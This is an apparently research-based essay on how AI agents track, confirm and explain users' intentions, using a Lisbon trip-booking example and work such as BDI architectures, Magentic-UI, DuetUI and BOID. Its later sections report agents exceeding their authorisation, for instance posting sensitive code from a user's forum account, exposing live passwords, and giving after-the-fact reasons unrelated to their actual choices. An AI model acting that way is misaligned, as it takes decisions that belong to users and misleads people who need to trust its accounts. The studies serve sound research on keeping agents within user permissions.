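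In the goal-shift tests, the models usually failed to reconsider. A BDI agent could monitor "the conference takes place in Lisbon" as a condition of the trip, but a BDI program has no special ability to infer from "they've moved it online" that the condition is now false. It would need something like StateForge's tracker to interpret the remark and update its goals and beliefs.

The two designs could therefore complement each other, although none of these studies combined them. Suppose the agent has already bought the €510 ticket when the friend cancels. The tracker would put the hotel back on the list, bringing the total to €670. To lower the total, the agent would also need to know that it has paid for the flight and can undo the purchase. It could then offer to return the ticket for a refund and book the original €580 trip, if the €420 fare is still available.

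## How can a user see, correct and approve what an agent intends to do?

The Lisbon agent can keep its record of the user's requirements up to date and still have one of them wrong. The user is best placed to catch the mistake, but only if the agent shows them its plan while they can still change it. But if the agent asks about every step, it saves the user little work.

### Most systems treat wishes and decisions alike

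An agent could decide when to ask by considering how firmly the user wants something. Ram and colleagues found that existing systems almost never do this. They searched eleven conferences and journals on human-computer interaction for papers published between January 2016 and August 2026. Of the 1,352 they found, they kept those that presented a concrete system in which the user's wishes shaped an open-ended result, such as a text or a design. Adding five papers they already knew brought the total to 198.

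They classified each system by six properties, or facets, of the intent it acts on:

| Facet | Possible values | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Grain: how detailed is it? | An end state, a concrete operation, or exact movements such as clicks | "Get me to Lisbon" is an end state |
| Gap: why are details missing? | Any reasonable choice will do, the user has an unstated answer, or the user hasn't decided | The user may not have decided what a refund is worth |
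| Commitment: how firm is it? | A desire, an intention, or no distinction | The user "would like" a refundable ticket |
| Explicitness: did the user state it? | Explicit or implicit | The €600 limit is explicit |
| Provenance: who determined it? | The user, the system, or both | The agent may pick the departure time |
| Temporal scope: how long does it count? | For one turn, with fading influence, or until someone changes it | The limit should hold until the user changes it |

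The facets describe how a system treats its users' input, because readers can't tell from a paper what those users had in mind. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 50 papers and resolved their disagreements. Only one person classified each of the other papers, so the broad patterns are more reliable than any single entry.

Commitment was the least developed facet. Almost all the systems act on whatever the user communicates, without distinguishing a tentative wish from a firm decision. Ram and colleagues could list the methods that systems use for the other facets, but for commitment they could only describe what the values would mean.

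One proposal is that a system should estimate the user's commitment separately from its own confidence that it has understood the user. If the system has probably identified an intention but the user holds it weakly, it could show a preview or make a suggestion. If the user holds the intention firmly, the system may be justified in carrying it out. Users could also mark parts of a request as provisional, or leave them open, while committing to the rest.

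The Lisbon agent can be nearly certain that the user would like a refundable ticket, because they said so, but it doesn't know how much they would give up for one. Under this proposal, it would show them the refundable trip and its price before it chose. It could search for flights without asking, since the user clearly means to go.

Nobody has tested the proposal. A user's firm intention also isn't enough to make an action safe, because the user may be determined to go to Lisbon while the agent has the dates wrong. An agent should also consider whether it can undo the action, and show the user a non-refundable booking even when they are clearly committed to the trip.

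The review covers creative work such as writing, coding and design. It excludes systems that only monitor, configure or operate something, so its finding may not hold for booking agents. The distinction probably matters more for them, because an unwanted ticket can be harder to undo than an unwanted paragraph.

### Editing the plan before the agent starts

Some agents already show users a plan and wait for approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and work with files. The user and the agent settle the plan together, a process called co-planning. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes its plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out. The user can edit the list directly, ask for changes in a message or have the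 agent write a new plan. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan, and it needs their approval again if it has to replan later.

For example, a user might ask the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent might plan to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, they can change that step. The request was clear, but the agent lacked a fact about how to carry it out.

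The agent and the user work from the same list in ordinary language. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would be more flexible but harder for people to understand. The Lisbon plan might look like this:

```
1. Buy the €420 ticket to Lisbon
2. Book the €80 hotel for two nights
```

A user could easily approve this without realising that the ticket is non-refundable. The list contains the agent's intentions but not the beliefs and priorities behind them. One person who tried Magentic-UI had a similar problem when the agent assumed they didn't live in Washington state and looked up Seattle Aquarium prices on that basis. The Lisbon plan would be easier to check if the first step read "Buy the €420 ticket (no refunds), because the refundable one would bring the total to €670".

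Magentic-UI also has a guard that checks each action just before the agent carries it out, whereas an adoption filter checks a plan before the agent commits to it. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent must ask the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but it can take one that is never irreversible, such as scrolling, without asking. If an action might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, the agent uses a language model to decide whether to ask. Paying for a ticket often takes one click, so the user's protection may depend on whether the model correctly identifies what the button does.

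Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of human help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. A language model played the user, and the agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Who helped the agent | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A simulated user running on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| A simulated user who had a human-written plan for solving the question | 51.9% | 10% |

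The simulated users commented on the plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and answered the question themselves if the agent had no answer. The user with the written plan supplied the final answer for 18% of the questions, so only part of the improvement came from better planning. Each GAIA question also has one correct answer, whatever the user prefers. The experiment shows that an agent benefits from the help of someone who knows how to do the task, but it does not show that co-planning brings the agent's work closer to what a particular person wants. Newer models need less help with such questions, but they would still need information about the user's preferences.

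In a small study, 12 people used Magentic-UI in hour-long sessions to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium tickets at the same time. Seven of them edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't incorporate their changes, and one of them said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

Participants wanted to approve payments, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action. The Lisbon user, for example, might want to answer "yes, but for one night", which changes the plan without rejecting the trip. Another planning tool, AMBIPOM, described in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), lets users give feedback on a particular part of a plan or change the plan's overall structure.

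Approval protects users only if they check what they approve, and some participants didn't. One noticed that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." An agent that asks for approval too often may encourage users to approve without checking. The Lisbon agent could wait to ask until just before it pays.

### Preferences that form during the task

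Co-planning works best when users know what they want before the agent starts, but often they don't. In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to design their ideal interface for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. All 12 worked out what they wanted in stages, starting with a basic idea and revising it when they saw a result. One said, "after I see something, I might have different ideas." This matches the earlier interviews with travellers.

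DuetUI, the system that Xu and colleagues then built, creates an interface for the task and keeps changing it as the user works. In their example, a user named Harry wants to visit Barcelona but skips the question about his budget. After the agent shows him some flights and hotels, he sets a limit of about €1,000 and says he would prefer an Airbnb. The agent also records his clicks. When he sorts the listings by price and looks near the Sagrada Família, it infers that he is careful with money and interested in the church, and later recommends affordable sights nearby.

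Users don't have to state every preference, but a click is weak evidence of what they want. Harry might look for a room near the Sagrada Família only because he has heard of it. A mistaken recommendation would do him little harm, but an agent that booked a room on the same evidence would be acting as if he had already decided to stay there.

Xu and colleagues compared DuetUI with Stitch, a Google tool that designs interfaces, in a study with 24 people. Participants spent about 20 seconds per task writing or choosing prompts with DuetUI, compared with 49 seconds with Stitch. They went back and forth with DuetUI about seven times, compared with twice with Stitch. They felt DuetUI was more efficient and better suited to their tasks, but the total time per task was about the same.

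The comparison somewhat favours DuetUI because it produces a travel plan, whereas Stitch, as one participant pointed out, only designs a program for making one. The outside services were simulated, so nobody made a real booking. The study gives some support for letting people revise their wishes as they go, but it doesn't show that they end up with better trips.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2025) studied a similar process for writing tasks in *IntentFlow*. Their tool turns a prompt into a stable goal, such as writing a scientific article, and an editable list of detailed requirements, such as keeping it short, and links each requirement to the text it affects. The 12 people in their study tried out requirements, checked their effect on the text, and gradually settled on which to keep. Kim and colleagues recommend supporting this "progressive commitment" by letting users compare versions before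 they commit to one. This is one practical way to separate wishes from decisions, since users make the distinction themselves.

How an agent should involve the user also depends on why a detail is missing. In the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed, designers tend to match the method to the kind of gap:

| Why the detail is missing | Common method | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| The user hasn't decided | Show several options | Show all three trips, at €580, €590 and €670 |
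| Any reasonable choice will do | Fill in a default that the user can edit | Pick a departure time and show it in the plan |
| The user has an unstated answer | Propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct | "I assume you want to stay near the venue" |

An agent that uses the wrong method can waste the user's time, for example by suggesting ten hotels to someone who already has one in mind. It can also make a choice for the user, since someone who hasn't decided about refunds may accept a default. Most of the reviewed systems use one method throughout, even if the user's needs change.

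### Asking the agent why

A user who sees an unexpected step in a plan will often want to know why it is there. BDI programs are well suited to explaining this because they choose actions using stored goals and beliefs, which they can look up afterwards. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a design by Harbers and colleagues in which the agent logs its beliefs, goals and actions, then selects the relevant ones when someone asks for an explanation.

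*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) builds such answers from desires, beliefs and "valuings", which record that the agent prefers one option to another. To find the desire behind an action, the agent starts at the action and moves up its tree of goals. To find the beliefs, it looks for the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives. Suppose the Lisbon agent has considered all three trips and the user asks why it chose the €420 ticket. Its answer might contain these items, with D for a desire, B for a belief and V for a valuing:

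```
D:  reach Lisbon for the conference
B:  the refundable ticket with two nights costs €670, and the limit is €600
V:  refundable ticket, one night  <  non-refundable ticket, two nights
```

The valuing is probably the most useful part for the user because it shows an assumption they can correct. Both trips in that line fit the budget, and the agent chose between them by assuming, without being told, that the second night mattered more to the user than the refund.

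An LLM agent can explain an action convincingly without checking any record of why it acted. Such agents often depart from the plans they state, so a reason the model writes afterwards may have had nothing to do with the choice. The harness can explain the action more reliably by using the records that controlled it.

Even a correct explanation can be annoying if it is too long or unnecessary. Eva kept its answers short by citing the lowest goal in its plan that the user didn't already know about. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people when they would want an explanation and what it should contain. In one scenario, a user asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding anything.

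The 33 participants, from several academic institutions, each read at least three of six such scenarios online. They rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. With each extra point of surprise, the odds of wanting one were 3.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 77%.

They also rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). The right-hand column gives rough equivalents for the Lisbon trip:

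| Content of the explanation | Average rating | Lisbon equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 | "A refundable ticket would bring the trip to €670, and your limit is €600." |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 | The same, plus "Then I'll open the hotel's website." |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 | A list of every fare and room rate |
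| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 | A list of all the remaining steps |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 | "I'm arranging your trip." |
| Only the action | 1.53 | "I'm buying the €420 ticket." |

The low scores for the last two are unsurprising because the user already knows the goal and can see the action. The preference for a few relevant facts over a long list is more informative. The participants read about an imaginary robot and rated how useful each explanation seemed. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped them notice a mistake.

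Wang and colleagues turned these results into two procedures for programs that run on Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter. The robot keeps a list of the actions its user expects to follow each other. When it is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains the action and then adds it to the list. To build the explanation, it collects the conditions of its current plan and of the larger plans it is part of, then looks for the next action that will change one of those conditions. In the kitchen, the robot would report that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

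The list records which actions the user expects, but not the reasons for them. If a booking agent explained once why it was buying a non-refundable ticket, it would treat the next such purchase as expected, even if the user had more to lose that time. The agent would need another rule for expensive actions. Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested their procedures with users or on a real robot.

### Finding the point of disagreement

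A single explanation may miss what the user is actually confused about. In the method that Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, developed, the user can keep asking. Each side starts with its own account of what the agent believed, planned, observed and did at each moment. The conversation begins with a question about why the agent did or didn't do something, and works backward:

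| Question | Answer | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | The plan that led to it | One side doesn't know the plan, or gives another plan priority |
| Why this plan? | The beliefs that made it applicable | One side doesn't share a belief |
| Why this belief? | The observation behind it, or an earlier plan that added it | Only one side knows of the observation |

The agent can also ask the user why they expected something else. In one example, a rover stops before it reaches its sampling site. The human asks why it didn't move on, and the rover asks why it should have. They agree on its location and goal, but the human thought the ground was still safe. The rover replies that it had observed the ground becoming unsafe two time steps before the expected move. In another, the human asks why a robot didn't inspect a wall, and says this job has priority over inspecting some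 barrels. The robot had given both jobs equal priority, so it now knows where they disagree, but the dialogue ends without the robot telling the human.

For the Lisbon trip, this method could distinguish between two reasons a user might ask why the agent didn't buy the refundable ticket. They may have thought the ticket was cheaper than it was, in which case they need to know the price. Or they may have expected the refund to take priority over the second night, in which case the agent needs to change the booking. An explanation that mentioned only the €600 limit wouldn't show which reason applied.

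Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will reveal a cause of the disagreement, such as an unknown plan, a different priority or a different observation. The proofs assume that both sides apply the program's rules correctly and forget nothing, but a traveller can't be expected to do this.

Software agents played both parts in the example dialogues, and Dennis and Oren chose short ones from a much larger number. Many of the others contained digressions that would seem pointless to a person. Dennis and Oren suggest asking "why" only about points on which the two sides differ. They haven't tested the method with people, and it identifies a disagreement without settling it.

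### Who came up with the idea?

When an agent shows options and explains its choices, it also influences what the user wants. In the DuetUI study, four of the 24 participants were uneasy about losing some freedom and felt they had to follow the system's reasoning. One compared the system to an "impatient customer service agent". Another said they just picked an option when several looked alike. But participants also found the suggestions useful, and one said the system brought up details they would have missed.

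Ram and colleagues are more concerned about influence that users don't notice. When people repeatedly accept a system's suggestions, they may come to believe that the ideas were their own. The review calls the resulting intents *induced*. It cites only one study of this effect, on a tool for designing rooms in virtual reality, so it isn't clear how common the effect is or whether it happens with travel plans.

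A system can also steer users without giving them false memories. If the Lisbon agent shows only the €580 trip, the user may accept it and never learn that a refundable ticket with one night costs €590. Their approval would be genuine, but they might have chosen differently from a longer list. The agent can also fill in a detail the user never thinks about, such as the distance from the hotel to the venue.

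Ram and colleagues therefore recommend recording who contributed each part of an intent and showing this to the user. Few systems do so now. One exception is CoExploreDS, a tool for exploring design ideas, which marks each part according to whether the user or the AI wrote it. For the Lisbon trip, the record might look like this:

```
part of the plan           who introduced it    what the user did
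-------------------------------------------------------------------
conference in Lisbon       user                 asked for it
at most €600               user                 asked for it
refundable ticket          user                 said "I would like"
non-refundable ticket      agent                accepted it with the plan
hotel next to the venue    agent                made no comment
```

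Without the middle column, a later step might treat the hotel's location as something the user had asked for. The right-hand column, which goes slightly beyond the proposal, is just as important. A user who compares all three trips and chooses the non-refundable ticket has made a decision, even though the agent suggested that ticket, but someone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the refund terms has not decided in the same sense. Neither column can show whether the user read the terms, so the agent would still have to state them clearly before it paid.

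Ram and colleagues also suggest using the record to hold whoever introduced an intent responsible for its consequences. This works for the hotel next to the venue, which was entirely the agent's idea. It works less well for the ticket, because the agent proposed it, the user accepted it, and the developers decided how many alternatives the user would see.

The record could also help the agent when it has to change its plan. If room prices rose and the trip no longer fitted the budget, the agent could first look for a cheaper hotel further from the venue, because the user never asked to stay near it. It would have to ask the user before it cut the stay to one night or went over €600.

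## What does the BDI model leave out of a user's intent?

The Lisbon agent can record that the user desires a refundable ticket, but that record doesn't include how much the user would give up for one, or whether the agent may spend the user's air miles to get it. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff argue for "the necessity (though not the adequacy)" of beliefs, desires and intentions. Some decision theorists at the time thought that an agent didn't need all three, while some sociologists and researchers on distributed AI thought that it needed more.

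### How much is a refund worth?

Rao and Georgeff's logic grew out of decision theory. They started from a decision tree in which some branches are the agent's choices and others are chance events, with a probability for each chance event and a payoff for each outcome. They turned the tree into possible worlds, attaching the probabilities to the agent's beliefs and the payoffs to its desires. They then reduced the probabilities and payoffs to 0 or 1, so the agent either desires something or doesn't. They did this because designers often lack good estimates of the numbers, and because a decision tree doesn't cover commitment to earlier decisions.

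For the Lisbon trip, the agent needs the numbers. Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation and *p* is the chance that the user will have to cancel. These are the expected costs of the two trips that fit the budget:

```
refundable ticket, one night:         (1 − p) × €590
non-refundable ticket, two nights:    €420 + (1 − p) × €160

saving with the refundable ticket:    €430 × p − €10
```

If the user is certain to go, the two-night trip is €10 cheaper. As the risk of cancelling rises, the refundable trip becomes cheaper, and the second night has to be worth more to the user to make up the difference:

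| Chance of cancelling | Expected saving with the refundable, one-night trip | Two nights are better if the second is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €11.50 | €12 |
| 10% | €33 | €37 |
| 30% | €119 | €170 |

So the agent needs to know how likely the user is to cancel and what a second night is worth to them. A record that both are "desired" contains neither number. If the chance of cancelling is above about 18%, the €670 trip has a lower expected cost than the €580 one, so a user who set the budget to save money might want to reconsider it.

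The graded BDI model of Casali, Godo and Sierra (2009) adds the numbers that the basic model leaves out. A belief's degree represents how far the agent takes a statement to be true. The degree of a positive or negative desire represents how strongly the agent prefers or rejects an outcome. For an intention, the agent calculates a separate degree for each plan that would achieve the goal, weighing the benefit of reaching the goal against the cost. They used the model to build an agent that recommends holidays. *Validation and Experimentation of a Tourism Recommender Agent* (2008) reports that agents with graded attitudes gave better results than agents with all-or-nothing ones.

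A recommender leaves the decision to the tourist, so a slightly wrong number does little harm. A booking agent would act on the number, and few travellers could say whether they want a refund to degree 0.6 or 0.8. The graded intention also differs from Bratman's, which is a commitment and is supposed to survive small changes. If the graded intention measures costs and benefits, it may change whenever a price does.

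A designer could use numbers to choose among options and keep a separate record of what the user has decided. Martha Pollack described a similar combination in a 1999 panel discussion of the BDI model, published by Georgeff and colleagues. No agent can optimise over every possible course of action, so its commitments should first reduce the options. It can then compare the remaining ones using methods from economics.

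### Wishes that don't exist yet

The user may not have a number to give because they haven't formed a preference. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raised a broader form of this problem in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a study of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had assumed that what people say and do reflects an underlying plan. Suchman found the same assumption in Allen, Perrault and Cohen's work on speech acts.

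Suchman begins by comparing two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course, relates every move to it and, when something unexpected happens, changes the plan before responding. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. The Trukese navigator can point toward the destination at any moment but can't describe the course. In Suchman's view, all action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have planned it. Plans are resources for thinking about what to do, but they don't determine what people then do.

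Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller will also be looking at the ground. A request to an agent can leave out detail for the same reason, and nobody can make one complete. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, because each explanation contained new things to explain, and the students eventually gave up.

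Suchman also thinks that people often don't know in advance what outcome they want. They come across something they like and only then identify it as what they had been aiming for. An observer can always make such behaviour look planned afterwards. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers, and explained contradictions by supposing, for example, that the counsellor had changed their mind. So if an agent finds a plan that fits everything a user has clicked on, this is weak evidence that the user had that plan.

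Bratman can answer part of Suchman's criticism, because he never thought that plans spell out every step. Suchman quotes the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin, who wrote that Trukese navigation involves no planning "unless the intention to proceed to a particular island can be considered a plan". For Bratman, that intention is a partial plan, with a fixed end and a course that the navigator fills in along the way. Much of Suchman's criticism therefore applies more to programs that treat a plan as a complete list of instructions than to Bratman's account of planning.

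Pollack said on the panel that an agent that always formed complete plans would commit itself to too much and rule out too many later options. An agent therefore needs a way to decide when to add detail, and Pollack knew of nobody who had investigated this at the time. Bratman's rule sets only a minimum, which is that a plan needs as much detail as the agent believes it requires by now. Under that rule, the Lisbon agent could search for flights today and leave the type of ticket open until it has to pay.

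But a partial plan leaves only the means open, while the Lisbon user may be undecided about an end, such as whether they care about a refund at all. Plan recognition can't infer a preference the user hasn't formed yet. Eva, the vaccination assistant, assumed by default that users knew what time they wanted. An agent would also need a way to record "no preference yet", which isn't a belief, a desire or an intention. It could then show the user some options instead of guessing what they prefer.

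### Wanting a result without allowing the means

Suppose the agent can log in to the user's airline account and finds enough points there to bring the refundable trip under €600. Spending them would satisfy every condition in the request. It would also pass Bratman and colleagues' filter, since it conflicts with none of the plans already adopted. The context of an AgentSpeak plan usually covers only whether the plan can work. The agent could therefore run all these checks and still not know whether the user would let it spend the points.

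Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents overstep in this way. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. They wrote a contract for each one, with the instruction, the conditions for completing the task and the actions that were off limits. For one case about a programming error, it looked roughly like this:

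```
instruction:   find out why the code won't compile, and consult the forum
completed if:  the agent reports the correct fix
off limits:    posting on the forum from the user's account
```

The agent received the instruction but not the list of forbidden actions, so it had to work out the limits itself. In one run, it posted a reply containing sensitive code on the forum, then reported the correct fix. A test of the fix alone would have counted this run as a success.

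Zhang and colleagues created 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The simulated services allowed the forbidden action, but the agent could finish each task without it. A simulated user replied if the agent made contact, and refused anything off limits. Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on whether the agent had overstepped.

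The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. It was almost the same in completed runs (19.1%), and more reasoning made no overall difference. These comparisons are more informative:

| Type of run | Agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| An ordinary pressure, such as an unclear instruction | 23.5% |
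| The same tasks with a malicious message planted instead | 17.6% |
| The agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| The agent didn't consult the user before finishing | 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' result shows that agents often overstep under ordinary pressure, without anyone trying to trick them. It doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them, because they modelled every task on a case in which an agent had gone too far and built in some pressure to do so again. Everyday tasks may be much less tempting. On the other hand, the judge could have missed some oversteps, because it looked only for the actions listed in each contract.

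One of those pressures is an instruction like the Lisbon user's, which gives conflicting goals without ranking them and which no option fully satisfies. Another is an old instruction that still seems to apply, as in intent drift.

Consulting the user is only correlated with overstepping less. The correlation held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the area of the task, but some tasks may make agents both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user was also unusually good at answering, because it always had a clear goal and repeated questions never made it less willing to answer.

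Agents seem to stay within a user's permissions more reliably when they have them in writing. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. Claude Code went beyond the task in 17.1% of scenarios without the statement, and in none of the same scenarios with it. Qu and colleagues see this mainly as a problem for testing, since an agent that has read the limits no longer has to infer them. It also gives designers a reason to ask users about limits and store the answers.

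*SNARE* (2026) found a similar problem in 19.51% of coding runs. In one example, a user asked only for a database to be moved to a new format, but all four agents tested exposed a live system's passwords. The test scenarios were designed to bring out such behaviour, so this figure isn't an everyday rate either, and its closeness to 19.2% is probably a coincidence.

### Adding obligations

Some BDI researchers added such limits to the model long before LLM agents existed. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) added obligations to the agent's beliefs, intentions and desires. They describe desires as motives from inside the agent and obligations as motives from outside, and they count prohibitions and permissions as obligations.

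Each of the four parts consists of "if-then" rules. The agent starts with what it has observed and adds the conclusions of its rules one at a time. It can't use a rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already added, so when two rules conflict, the earlier one wins. For the airline points, the relevant rules might be:

```
belief:      if I spend the points, the user can't use them later
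intention:   go to Lisbon
obligation:  if the user hasn't approved it, don't spend the points
desire:      if the points cover the difference, spend them
```

Broersen and colleagues call an agent social if it puts its obligations before its desires, and selfish if it does the opposite. When an agent wants to spend the points but is obliged not to, whichever it adds first blocks the other, so a social agent ends up with "don't spend the points" and a selfish agent with "spend them". Both kinds of agent put beliefs before everything else, because letting desires override beliefs would be wishful thinking.

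One of their examples resembles the Lisbon trip. Someone intends to go to a conference and is obliged to keep the cost down, either by combining a cheap flight with a better hotel or by combining an expensive flight with a budget hotel. The traveler would like the better hotel, but a secretary has already booked the expensive flight. A social agent would take the budget hotel, while a selfish one would take the better hotel and break the obligation.

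The position of intentions matters too. Broersen and colleagues describe a *stable* agent, whose earlier intentions override both its obligations and its desires. If the Lisbon agent were stable and had already decided to spend the points, it would spend them even if the user then told it not to. This can make sense for someone who has conflicting duties of their own, but an agent that acts for a user should put the user's prohibitions before its own plans. Ranking obligations above intentions, as in the order of the letters in BOID, would do this.

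The agent also has to work out the consequences of an option before committing to it. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and must warn Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable. If Al compared only the two tasks, he would overlook the duty to warn Bob, which arises only if he decides against Bob's task. The agent therefore rechecks its beliefs after each new conclusion, and the full version of BOID builds several complete outcomes before choosing one.

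The simple version doesn't account for how strong an obligation or desire is, so a social agent's slightest obligation overrides its strongest desire. It also depends on somebody having written the right obligation. If no rule mentions the points, nothing blocks the desire to spend them, and the agents in the authority study were in much the same position. A designer could instead require approval for any payment or message unless a rule permits it, but someone would still have to decide which actions are risky enough to need approval by default.

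Later work on BOID has concentrated on how agents choose their goals. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes a revised architecture, part of a project to make explicit an agent's reasons for adopting a goal and prioritizing it over others. This could help a booking agent decide whether to adopt what the user wants as a goal.

### The user's interests and other people

An agent can stay within its authority and still do harm. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight home, which lands at three in the morning, and mentions a two-hour drive afterwards. The user intends this trip and has approved the booking, but driving at that hour is dangerous for the user and for other people on the road.

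The BDI model can represent part of this. The agent can believe that the drive is risky and have a goal that nobody gets hurt. But Eva's rule for adopting goals wouldn't stop the booking, because it checks only whether the agent has the opposite goal, and the agent has no goal that the user not take this flight. To notice the conflict, the agent has to work out the booking's consequences, as BOID agents do.

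The BDI model has no separate category for what is good for the user. Broersen and colleagues list a conflict between a desire to smoke and a desire to be healthy, which treats health as one more thing the person wants. If the person didn't care about their health, there would be no conflict to resolve. A designer could add an obligation to protect the user's health, but then the agent would have to decide when to overrule an adult who knows the risks. An agent that always put this obligation first might refuse to book the night flight, when most users would probably prefer a warning.

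The model can also leave out other people. Broersen and colleagues write that others matter to their agent only as far as its norms and social commitments represent them. The drivers on the road count only if someone has written a rule that covers them. BOID includes such rules and ranks them by priority, but the designer has to supply the rules and choose the ranking. Broersen still presented "An ethical BOID?" as a question in *How to make the BOID ethical* (2020), nearly twenty years after the first paper.

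Preventing harm and enforcing permissions are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety, privacy, finances or similar interests in one task but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, 36.6% of the oversteps involved no direct harm, so a test for harm alone would have missed them. For example, an assistant that deletes old promotions when the user asked only for suggestions does no damage, but it makes a decision that was the user's to make.

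### Learning and keeping records current

A person's wishes and permissions also change from one trip to the next, and early BDI agents had no built-in way to learn from this. The organisers of the panel that Pollack took part in suggested to the participants that the basic model wasn't suited to systems that have to learn, and that its design had no explicit place for other agents.

Pollack answered that Bratman's theory explains how intentions focus an agent's reasoning. The theory has to be compatible with some account of learning and social behaviour, but it doesn't have to supply one, and Pollack had seen no evidence of a conflict. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone building an agent to add learning or social behaviour.

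Milind Tambe compared BDI systems with Soar, a model of human cognition used to build agents, and found the two largely compatible. For instance, a selected operator in Soar does much the same job as an intention in a BDI system. But BDI systems seemed to lack two of Soar's mechanisms. *Chunking* lets an agent learn from problems it has solved, so it can solve similar ones faster. A *truth maintenance system* keeps the agent's information consistent as things change.

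Eva's recorded reasons and StateForge's list of conclusions serve much the same purpose as truth maintenance, so newer systems have at least partly filled this gap. Tambe also gave STEAM, a teamwork system he had built in Soar, as an example of how to deal with other agents. STEAM drew on Cohen and Levesque's work on joint intentions and Grosz's work on shared plans.

Machine learning has since become common in agents of this kind. In their 2025 survey, Agiollo and Omicini report that researchers propose dozens of new combinations of the two every year. They sort these by whether the learning serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They also include systems whose designers never mention BDI. For example, if an LLM agent stores its understanding of the world as text, they count the text as its beliefs. Including these systems helps them find relevant work, but it also makes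 the BDI model look more widely used than it is.

They expect learning to help agents adapt to new situations, cope with uncertainty and act without being explicitly programmed for each case. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards a program for good actions and penalises it for bad ones. In principle, a booking agent could treat the user's reactions to past trips as rewards and penalties to estimate how much they value a refund, which would supply some of the missing numbers. Doing this well would take more conference trips than most people make.

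Agiollo and Omicini also warn against what they call eliminativism, a term they take from Ricci and colleagues. They mean the tendency to drop ideas such as beliefs and goals from a design because a learned model seems to work without them. They concede that this may do no harm in simple systems with few agents, but think it weakens the engineering of larger ones. It could also affect users directly, because they can't read or correct an agent's picture of them if it exists only in the weights of a network.

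Learning can also make the problem of permission worse. Suppose the user has accepted a non-refundable ticket on each of their last three trips. The agent may infer that they don't mind losing a refund, and buy the €420 ticket without asking. But each approval was for one trip, and this time the user has said they'd like a refundable ticket. The authority study includes this type of pressure, where information from an earlier session looks relevant and the agent relies on it instead of checking the current session. It would be safer for the agent to store the pattern as a belief about the user, along with the trips it came from, and ask again before paying.
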